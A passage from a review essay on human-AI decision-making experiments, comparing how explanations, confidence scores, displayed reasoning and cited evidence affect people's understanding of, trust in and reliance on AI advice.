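People have to study an AI to do a prediction task, but they can ignore its explanations in a decision task. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether results from one task carry over to the other. The study used different people for each task, so it can't compare a person's predictions with the same person's decisions, but it collected trust ratings from both groups.

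Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. In one half of the session, the AI explained each judgement by showing four photographs of plates it classed as similar. In the other half, it listed the ingredients it had recognised.

One group of 183 people learned the true fat content of each meal and predicted the AI's answer. Another 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's recommendation and its explanations.

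| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| **Deciding with the AI's help** | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted it more when it showed similar plates. People who made decisions trusted it more when it listed ingredients, even though they caught fewer of its mistakes with those lists. Both differences in trust were small but statistically significant, and repeating the two experiments produced the same main results.

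Showing similar plates raised the share of mistakes people caught by 15 percentage points, but a developer who measured only understanding or trust would have missed this. The prediction test would have shown the two explanations to be equally good for understanding, and asking decision-makers which AI they trusted would have led the developer to choose the ingredient lists.

However, participants correctly predicted only 64% of the AI's answers on average. They knew the true fat content, so they could have predicted about 75% by assuming that the AI was always right. This suggests that they learned little about the AI from either explanation. A test in which people learned more might have shown a difference between the two explanations.

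Photographs of similar plates probably helped because they exposed cases where the AI had misidentified the dish. In one example, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the photographs beside the meal revealed the error. Fok and Weld's review includes this food task among those where explanations didn't let people verify the AI's recommendation. That seems right for the recommendation as a whole, since the photographs don't show how much fat is on the plate. But they did let people check whether the AI had recognised the dish, which apparently helped.

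Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks gave different results because prediction forces people to work through each explanation. When 11 other people made the decisions while thinking aloud, 8 of them preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction task had. The researchers suspect that talking made the participants think harder. Eleven people are too few to confirm this, but the result raises doubts about using think-aloud sessions to study how people normally make decisions.

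In the same study, people who saw explanations with the AI's recommendations rated their understanding (3.84 against 3.67) and trust (3.56 against 3.17) higher than people who saw recommendations alone, and they got more answers right (74% against 68%). This is weak evidence that understanding and trust rise together, because understanding was only self-rated and just 19 people saw recommendations alone. The test of correct answers also treated about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent, which overstates the certainty of the gain. Always following the AI would have given about 75% correct answers, so people could have improved as much just by becoming more willing to follow it.

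### Strengths first or weaknesses first

In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) controlled the order in which people saw a system's successes and failures, which is left to chance in everyday use. They analysed results from 110 university students who used a video-search tool to check whether kitchen staff had followed rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards.

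The tool recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples. Four rules depended on things it recognised well and four on things it recognised badly. Roughly half the students began with the rules that showed its strengths, and the others with those that showed its weaknesses. About half of each group also saw explanations, which marked the parts of a video that the tool's answer was based on and listed what it had detected there.

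Afterwards, the students estimated how accurately the tool recognised particular items. They also predicted whether the tool would count each of 12 video frames as a match for a given search.

Students who saw the tool's strengths first estimated more accurately how well it recognised the things it was good at, while the other students underestimated its performance on them. But the students who saw strengths first also more often misjudged whether the staff had followed the rules. The order explained roughly 6% of the variation in each measure, so neither effect was large.

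The students who made the worse decisions had a better mental model only of the tool's strengths. The two groups' estimates of its weaknesses didn't differ detectably, and knowing the weaknesses is what would have stopped a student from accepting a wrong result.

Nourani and colleagues suspect that some of the tool's weaknesses were hard to see. False matches appeared in a short list that students could easily check, but videos the tool missed were in a much longer list of supposed non-matches.

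Explanations had no detectable effect on the students' mistakes or on their estimates. The students correctly predicted 60% of the tool's matches whether or not they had explanations, when guessing would give 50%. Those with explanations were nonetheless more confident in their predictions. They also ran fewer searches for each rule, which could mean explanations made them more efficient or that they stopped checking sooner.

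The researchers attribute the extra mistakes to overreliance, but they didn't directly count how often students accepted the tool's wrong results. They inferred overreliance from the mistakes themselves and from the fact that students who saw strengths first reported using the explanations more. A student could also have made mistakes by searching for the wrong thing. The researchers didn't ask about trust either, so this is evidence about understanding and decisions, with trust as one possible link between them.

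Later work suggests that order may matter less in some settings. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box where a fictitious classifier had supposedly detected a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

In the first experiment, 60% of the boxes were in the right place overall. For some people the classifier improved from 40% to 80% halfway through, for others it declined from 80% to 40%, and for the rest it stayed at 60%. Average ratings of its accuracy and trustworthiness were almost identical in the three groups, at 3.06, 3.13 and 3.11 out of 7.

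Their behaviour differed slightly. On difficult photographs with a misplaced box, the boxes of people who had seen most of the errors early overlapped the wrong one by 19% on average, compared with 24% in each of the other groups. Early failures seem to have made people a little less willing to accept later ones, without changing what they said about the classifier.

In the second experiment, the classifier's accuracy changed between two sessions, and participants believed it had been updated in between. The order of the accuracy levels had no detectable effect on their trust ratings or on how much they agreed with the classifier in the second session. People may reset their expectations when they hear that a system is new.

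These experiments involved many more people than Nourani and colleagues' kitchen study, but they don't refute it. Pesenti and colleagues didn't test what people knew about the classifier. Their participants also had the evidence for each mistake in front of them, whereas the students in the kitchen study had to decide where to look. First impressions should matter more when people use them to decide what to check.

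### Familiar and unfamiliar decisions

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, made a more direct comparison than any of these studies. They proposed that a good explanation should improve people's understanding of the model, make them aware of when it is uncertain, and help them calibrate their trust in it. They then tested several kinds of explanation against all three standards.

Awareness of a model's uncertainty is easy to confuse with understanding of the model. A loan officer may correctly predict that the model will recommend refusal without knowing whether the estimated chance of default is 51% or 95%. The difference matters when the officer is deciding whether to look at the application again.

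Wang and Yin asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would commit another crime within two years, and 561 people to predict whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending, of the two subjects. Each person in the main experiments worked through 32 cases, and the model's confidence was high in some and low in others. For each case, they made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and then made a final one. At the end, they answered test questions about the model and rated their understanding of it.

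Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw one of four kinds of explanation: the importance of each feature, each feature's contribution to the prediction, similar cases, or a counterfactual.

The effects of the explanations differed greatly between the two tasks. A longer version of the research, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), added a third experiment and covered models of different complexity. Many of the explanations met none of the three standards on the task that people knew little about, but feature contributions met more of them on the more familiar task, even when the model was complex.

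That pattern fits the argument in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that people need their own intuitions about a task before an explanation can help them spot errors. Someone who learns that a defendant's age pushed the prediction towards reoffending can consider whether that seems reasonable, but most people don't know whether a particular elevation should make spruce more likely.

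The difference could have other causes. The reoffending and forest tasks differ in more than familiarity, and people may care more about getting a judgement about a person right. Feeling knowledgeable about crime also doesn't make someone good at predicting it. Comparing experienced and inexperienced people on a single task would better test whether knowledge makes explanations work.

An explanation can improve both understanding and calibration without one improvement causing the other. Suppose some loan officers learn how the model works from feature contributions, while others respond to them by slowing down and checking each case. The group would improve on both measures, but the officers who learned most about the model wouldn't be the ones who relied on it better. To rule this out, researchers would need to check whether the same people improved on both measures. Better still, they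 could train a randomly chosen group to understand the model and see whether that group relied on it more appropriately.

### Which measures moved

The table separates tested knowledge from self-rated understanding, and stated trust from behavior. "No clear change" means the researchers found no statistically significant difference, though a modest one is still possible in the smaller studies.

| Study | What varied | Understanding | Trust | Reliance and decisions |
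|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Page explaining an admissions algorithm | Quiz scores rose with three of the four pages | No clear change in its level | Not measured |
| Silva and colleagues | Kind of explanation | Not tested; ratings of explainability differed | No clear change | No clear change |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Visible or hidden formula, and number of features | Prediction was best with a visible two-feature formula | Confidence rose slightly in one experiment but not in its repeat | No closer following on ordinary apartments; a visible formula made people worse at correcting large errors in three of four experiments |
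| Buçinca and colleagues | Similar plates or a list of ingredients | Prediction was equally accurate | Higher with similar plates when predicting, and with ingredients when deciding | People caught more errors with similar plates |
| Nourani and colleagues | Strengths or weaknesses first | Strengths first gave better estimates of strengths but not of weaknesses | Not measured | Strengths first led to more mistakes |
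| Nourani and colleagues | With or without explanations | No clear change in prediction, but confidence rose | Not measured | No clear change in mistakes |
| Pesenti and colleagues | Order of the classifier's errors | Not tested | No clear change | Small change on difficult photographs in one of two experiments |
| Wang and Yin | Kind of explanation, on two tasks | Many kinds brought no improvement on the unfamiliar task | Many kinds brought no better calibration on the unfamiliar task | Counted as part of trust calibration |

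## Trust that changes without better understanding

Users' trust can change for better or worse even when they have learned nothing about the system. A loan officer may find an explanation reassuring even though it contains no information about the loan model. The officer may also use the model's confidence score to decide when to follow it, without knowing how the model works. Few experiments on either effect tested what people understood. This omission matters less in some of the experiments, because their explanations contained nothing to learn.

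### Explanations with nothing in them

In a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library's copying machine. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the researcher said "because I have to make copies", which hardly explains the request.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect with a mock nutrition app. They called an explanation *placebic* if it had the form of a reason but revealed nothing about the algorithm. Three groups of ten people planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. One group saw placebic explanations, for example that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the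 algorithm". Another saw real explanations, for example that the app used her age, weight and height to calculate her minimum calorie intake.

| People out of 10 who | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad that the app recommended | 0 | 4 | 4 |

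The study measured only how well people felt they understood the app, but they couldn't have learned much from the placebic text. Eight of ten people still felt they had understood the app, which resembles the illusion of explanatory depth.

With ten people per group, Eiband and colleagues described their results without testing them statistically. The placebic text also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, and all four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. The promise may have persuaded them more than the empty "because" did.

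*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared placebic explanations with actionable ones, which gave people something they could use. Users were equally satisfied with both, but only the actionable explanations improved their accuracy and raised their bonuses. The placebic ones helped no more than no explanation.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) did test understanding in *Quality Without Usefulness*, but with language models in place of human readers. Two models judged forecasts of a household's electricity use, with or without a prose explanation that a language model had written from SHAP values. Their tasks included predicting how a forecast would respond to changed inputs and estimating how large its error was. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks. On the error task, the models were right 41.7% of the time with the underlying data and 39.2% when they also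 had the explanation.

A control with placebic text showed that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised the language-model judges' stated confidence. The explanations also made the judges worse at flagging forecasts based on unusual inputs, the cases where a user most needs a warning. A language model's confidence rating doesn't measure human trust, so the experiment would need to be repeated with people.

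### Faithful words and random words

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied the explanation's fidelity and the model's accuracy separately. Participants sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, then sorted them again while seeing a classifier's verdicts. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. It highlighted the words that had most influenced its verdict, highlighted random words, or highlighted nothing. The researchers analysed answers from 286 people.

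| Average trust rating, by classifier accuracy | Influential words | Random words | No highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did, and highlighting words never raised trust. Highlighting random words lowered trust in the classifier with 76% accuracy, so participants had noticed something was wrong with the highlights. They could judge for themselves whether a tweet was offensive, which probably made it hard for any explanation to increase their trust in a bad classifier.

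Papenmeier and colleagues also measured behaviour, counting how often people abandoned a correct answer for the 97% classifier's wrong one. People did so in 36% of possible cases when they saw the influential words, 17% with random words and 6% with no highlighting. The group with no highlighting reported the most trust and was the least likely to switch to the wrong answer. But the classifier was so accurate that each person had at most one chance to be misled, and the researchers call this measure ambiguous.

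The study didn't test understanding, but its results illustrate why ratings can't replace a test. The 3% accurate classifier was the 97% accurate one trained on reversed labels, so it always gave the opposite answer. The two were equally predictable, and anyone who noticed could have reversed the bad one's answers and been right 97% of the time. Yet people rated the bad classifier's predictability at about 2 and the good one's at about 3, and they felt they understood the bad one less. They seem to have been rating how often the classifier's answers matched their own.

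People can also misjudge a system's accuracy because of how sensible its explanations look. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, regardless of the accuracy they had observed.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 paper by Lakkaraju and Bastani on how plausible but incorrect rationales can manipulate trust. Such rationales can mislead even experts. Suppose the bank's model penalises certain postcodes, where people usually have low incomes. A set of rules that mentions only income could reproduce nearly all of the model's refusals. A loan officer who read those rules might pass a prediction test and trust the model more, but still be wrong about the most important point, whether the model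 penalises postcodes.

But plausible explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible explanations that didn't reflect how it worked than when it gave none. Most tended to rely on their own intuition, which is easier to do when judging a pop song than a loan application.

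### Showing the AI's reasoning

Many chatbots now display the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. Users might hope to spot mistakes in it, particularly if they have information that the model lacks. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 people who played hiring managers.

Each participant studied ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 candidates, rating each one first alone and then with a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw ratings of education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, which mattered more than either of the other ratings. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this rating. Some participants saw no reasoning from the AI, some saw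 a brief version with one line of argument, and some saw an extensive version with three.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI when only the participant knew personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing personality fit | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

Agreement fell in every group once people had the extra knowledge, so they did use it. But agreement fell less when they could see the reasoning, and the length of the reasoning made no difference. The bank's loan officer is in the same position when an applicant mentions a hospital stay that isn't in the model's data. A page of fluent reasoning about missed payments may make the hospital stay seem less important than it is.

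Chen, Gao and Liang call agreement "trust", but it is reliance in the sense used here. They told participants what the AI lacked, but didn't test whether participants understood it any better. The smaller gain in accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean worse final decisions. The reasoning slightly improved decisions about the first 20 candidates, when following the AI was a good idea, so the groups that saw it started from a higher level.

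*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people who couldn't check an AI's answers. Reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer both made people more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Only two-sided "dual" explanations made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The test measured how people judged the answers, so it can't show whether those who improved had learned anything about how the AI works.

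### Persuasion and harmful changes of mind

Developers can prompt a language model to explain its answers more or less persuasively. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o predicted either whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course, and explained each prediction in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The 320 participants each made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether they had been right.

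No style of explanation changed how accurate people were. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI significantly more often than predictions alone did, and somewhat persuasive ones probably did too. Extremely persuasive ones didn't increase reliance further, perhaps because people found them unconvincing, but they made people slower to decide.

The researchers then looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only predictions followed the right ones noticeably more often than the wrong ones. Explanations made people follow both more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but it explains how reliance could rise without any gain in accuracy.

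Marusich and colleagues found that reliance rose with no sign of better understanding, though they didn't test understanding. They cite research by Martens and colleagues in which stories based on SHAP values greatly improved people's grasp of a model's reasoning without changing how often they agreed with the model.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied why explanations lead people to drop correct answers. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, before and after seeing an AI's answer. About half also saw a SHAP explanation. The AI was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that it was right only half the time. On average, each person switched from a right answer to a wrong one once, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

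Matschak and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to people's behaviour and questionnaire answers. People who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more harmful changes of mind. But among people with similar views on competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful changes. Transparency therefore seemed to reduce harmful changes directly but increase them indirectly through these two beliefs, and the indirect effect was larger.

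The evidence that people take less care when they can blame the AI is mostly correlational, though the idea is plausible and would matter a great deal at a bank. People filled in the questionnaire after making their decisions, so someone who had often deferred to the AI might have rated it as competent in order to justify deferring. The researchers did randomise whether people saw explanations, but this had correlations of only about 0.1 with trust, responsibility and harmful changes of mind. In a sample of 200, correlations that small could easily be due to chance. The study also measured how transparent the AI seemed to people, but not whether they understood it.

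### Confidence scores

In the examples so far, trust or reliance mostly rose without good reason. A display can also help people rely on a system at the right times without improving their understanding of how it works. The best-known case is the *confidence score*, a model's estimate of the chance that a particular prediction is correct.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to use eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases with feedback, participants made a prediction in each of 40 cases and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Some saw how many times out of ten the model was correct on similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures matched the model's real accuracy.

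Zhang and colleagues measured trust by how often people chose the AI's answer over their own. Without confidence scores, people did so about equally often whether the AI's confidence was high or low. When the scores were shown, people chose the AI's answer much more often if its confidence was above 80%, and slightly less often if it was below 60%. The same pattern appeared when people had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's answer.

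Participants didn't need to understand how the model worked to do this, because the score showed how likely it was to be right in each case. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure mental models, and suggest that a person with a good one could manage without the scores. Someone who depends on the scores has no such knowledge to use if the scores are removed.

Better-calibrated reliance didn't produce better decisions. The AI was right 75% of the time, and people working alone were right 65% of the time. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. Participants were less accurate than the AI even where its confidence was lowest, so their own judgment wasn't a good substitute. In some versions, participants knew a person's marital status and were told that the AI didn't, but this made no clear difference either.

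A follow-up experiment replaced the confidence scores with a SHAP chart, in which orange bars pushed the prediction towards a high income and blue bars towards a low one. Zhang and colleagues hoped that an ambivalent chart would warn people when the model was unsure, but it had no detectable effect. People chose the AI's answer about equally often at every level of model confidence, as they did with no extra information. Only nine people saw the charts, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The result still makes sense, because although the charts showed when the two sides were nearly balanced, people had to add up the bars in their heads to learn what a confidence score gives in one number.

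These results seemed to contradict Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which explanations improved people's decisions. Zhang and colleagues reread the published figures and found that every kind of help had made people accept the AI's verdict more often, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy rose anyway because the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone only 51%. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance by ten percentage points for right and wrong verdicts alike. With that AI, accuracy changes by:

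0.87 × 10 − 0.13 × 10 = 7.4 percentage points

As in the used-car experiment, this gain takes no ability to tell good advice from bad.

Confidence scores also have weaknesses. Many models' scores don't match their accuracy, and people may not know how to interpret a score in a complicated task. Scores from different systems can also be hard to compare, as the trivia tournament below shows.

### Explanations that cite evidence

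Gor and colleagues studied 23 experienced quiz players in tournaments where each team worked with two AI agents. On some questions, the humans first agreed on an answer without help, then saw each agent's answer, confidence score and explanation before giving a final answer. The humans' first answer was right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen agent's answer was right 59.4% of the time. The final answer was right 81.7% of the time, more often than if the team had always picked the better of the two agents' answers.

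Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question helped people switch away from wrong answers 12% more often. In one case, one of two agents agreed with the team's answer and reported 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. A player trusted the second agent's citation more because it referred to the text of the question. The team switched to the second agent's answer, which was correct.

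The confidence scores would have misled that team. When humans and AI disagreed, choosing the answer with the higher reported confidence worked barely better than chance. Different people had built the 16 agents, so 90% confidence from one agent didn't mean the same as 90% from another. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' participants had a single model whose scores the researchers had checked.

The researchers also analysed which features of an explanation were associated with correct answers and which with people choosing it. Explanations that reflected a good understanding of the question and had coherent reasoning were more often correct. People more often chose explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question. Citing specific evidence was the only leading feature for both correctness and choice.

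This is promising, but nobody randomly assigned the explanations, and Gor and colleagues point out that an agent may give better explanations when the question is easy. Players cited explanations as their reason for only a small share of the answers they revised.

The players may also have learned about the agents. When the two agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% later, and they tended to draft the better agents. The study didn't test understanding, so it can't separate the effect of checking a clue from the effect of knowing which agent to believe.

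*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when they only weakly support an answer. The quiz players could see the cited clue on the same screen, but a person who has to open a long report to check a citation may not bother.

### When a cue helps

The helpful cases seem to differ from the harmful ones in whether people could check the answer and whether what they saw was different for right and wrong answers.

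| Study | Could people check the answer? | Did the cue vary with correctness? | Effect | Was understanding tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiband and colleagues | No | No | More stated trust | Self-rated only |
| Papenmeier and colleagues | Yes, by reading the tweet | Little | No gain in stated trust | Self-rated only |
| Chen, Gao and Liang | Partly, using personality fit | No, the reasoning always supported the AI | More agreement | No |
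| Marusich and colleagues | Hardly | No, every explanation supported the AI | More reliance on right and wrong advice | No |
| Matschak and colleagues | Hardly | Little | No clear overall effect of explanations | Self-rated only |
| Zhang and colleagues, confidence scores | Hardly | Yes | Reliance fitted the model better, but accuracy didn't rise | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, SHAP charts | Hardly | Only if people compared the bars | No clear effect | No |
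| Gor and colleagues, cited clues | Yes, against the question | Yes | More switching away from wrong answers | No |

A cue should raise a person's trust only if it is more common with right answers than with wrong ones. The bank's model is right on 80 of 100 applications. If all 100 recommendations come with a fluent paragraph, each still has an 80% chance of being right, and a loan officer who trusts a recommendation more because of the prose is making a mistake.

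Now suppose the model sometimes cites a document that the officer can open, and that the document supports 60 of the 80 right recommendations but only 3 of the 20 wrong ones. The officer's estimate should change a lot:

chance of being right, if the document supports it = 60 / (60 + 3) ≈ 95%

chance of being right, if it doesn't = 20 / (20 + 17) ≈ 54%

The officer gets this benefit only by opening the document. If the model attaches a citation to every recommendation, the presence of a citation is no more informative than the fluent paragraph. Checking the citation gives the officer evidence that differs between right and wrong recommendations. This is why Fok and Weld's argument about verification fits the quiz players so well. It is also why a confidence score can help someone who has no way to check anything, since the score already varies with correctness if the model's developers have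 calibrated it.

The hiring experiment fits this pattern less well. Participants could see the most important rating and knew that the AI couldn't, yet they agreed with the AI more when they saw its reasoning. Being able to check an answer isn't enough if the explanation makes people less inclined to check it.

In Zhang and colleagues' income experiment, participants learned when to doubt the AI but had no better answer of their own. The quiz organisers chose questions on which humans and AI had different strengths, so a team that rejected an agent's answer often had a good alternative.

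These conclusions come from comparing experiments that differ in their tasks, participants and systems. A direct test would keep the advice the same across conditions and independently vary whether participants could check it and whether explanations differed between right and wrong answers. A prediction test before and after would also show whether participants came to understand the AI better.
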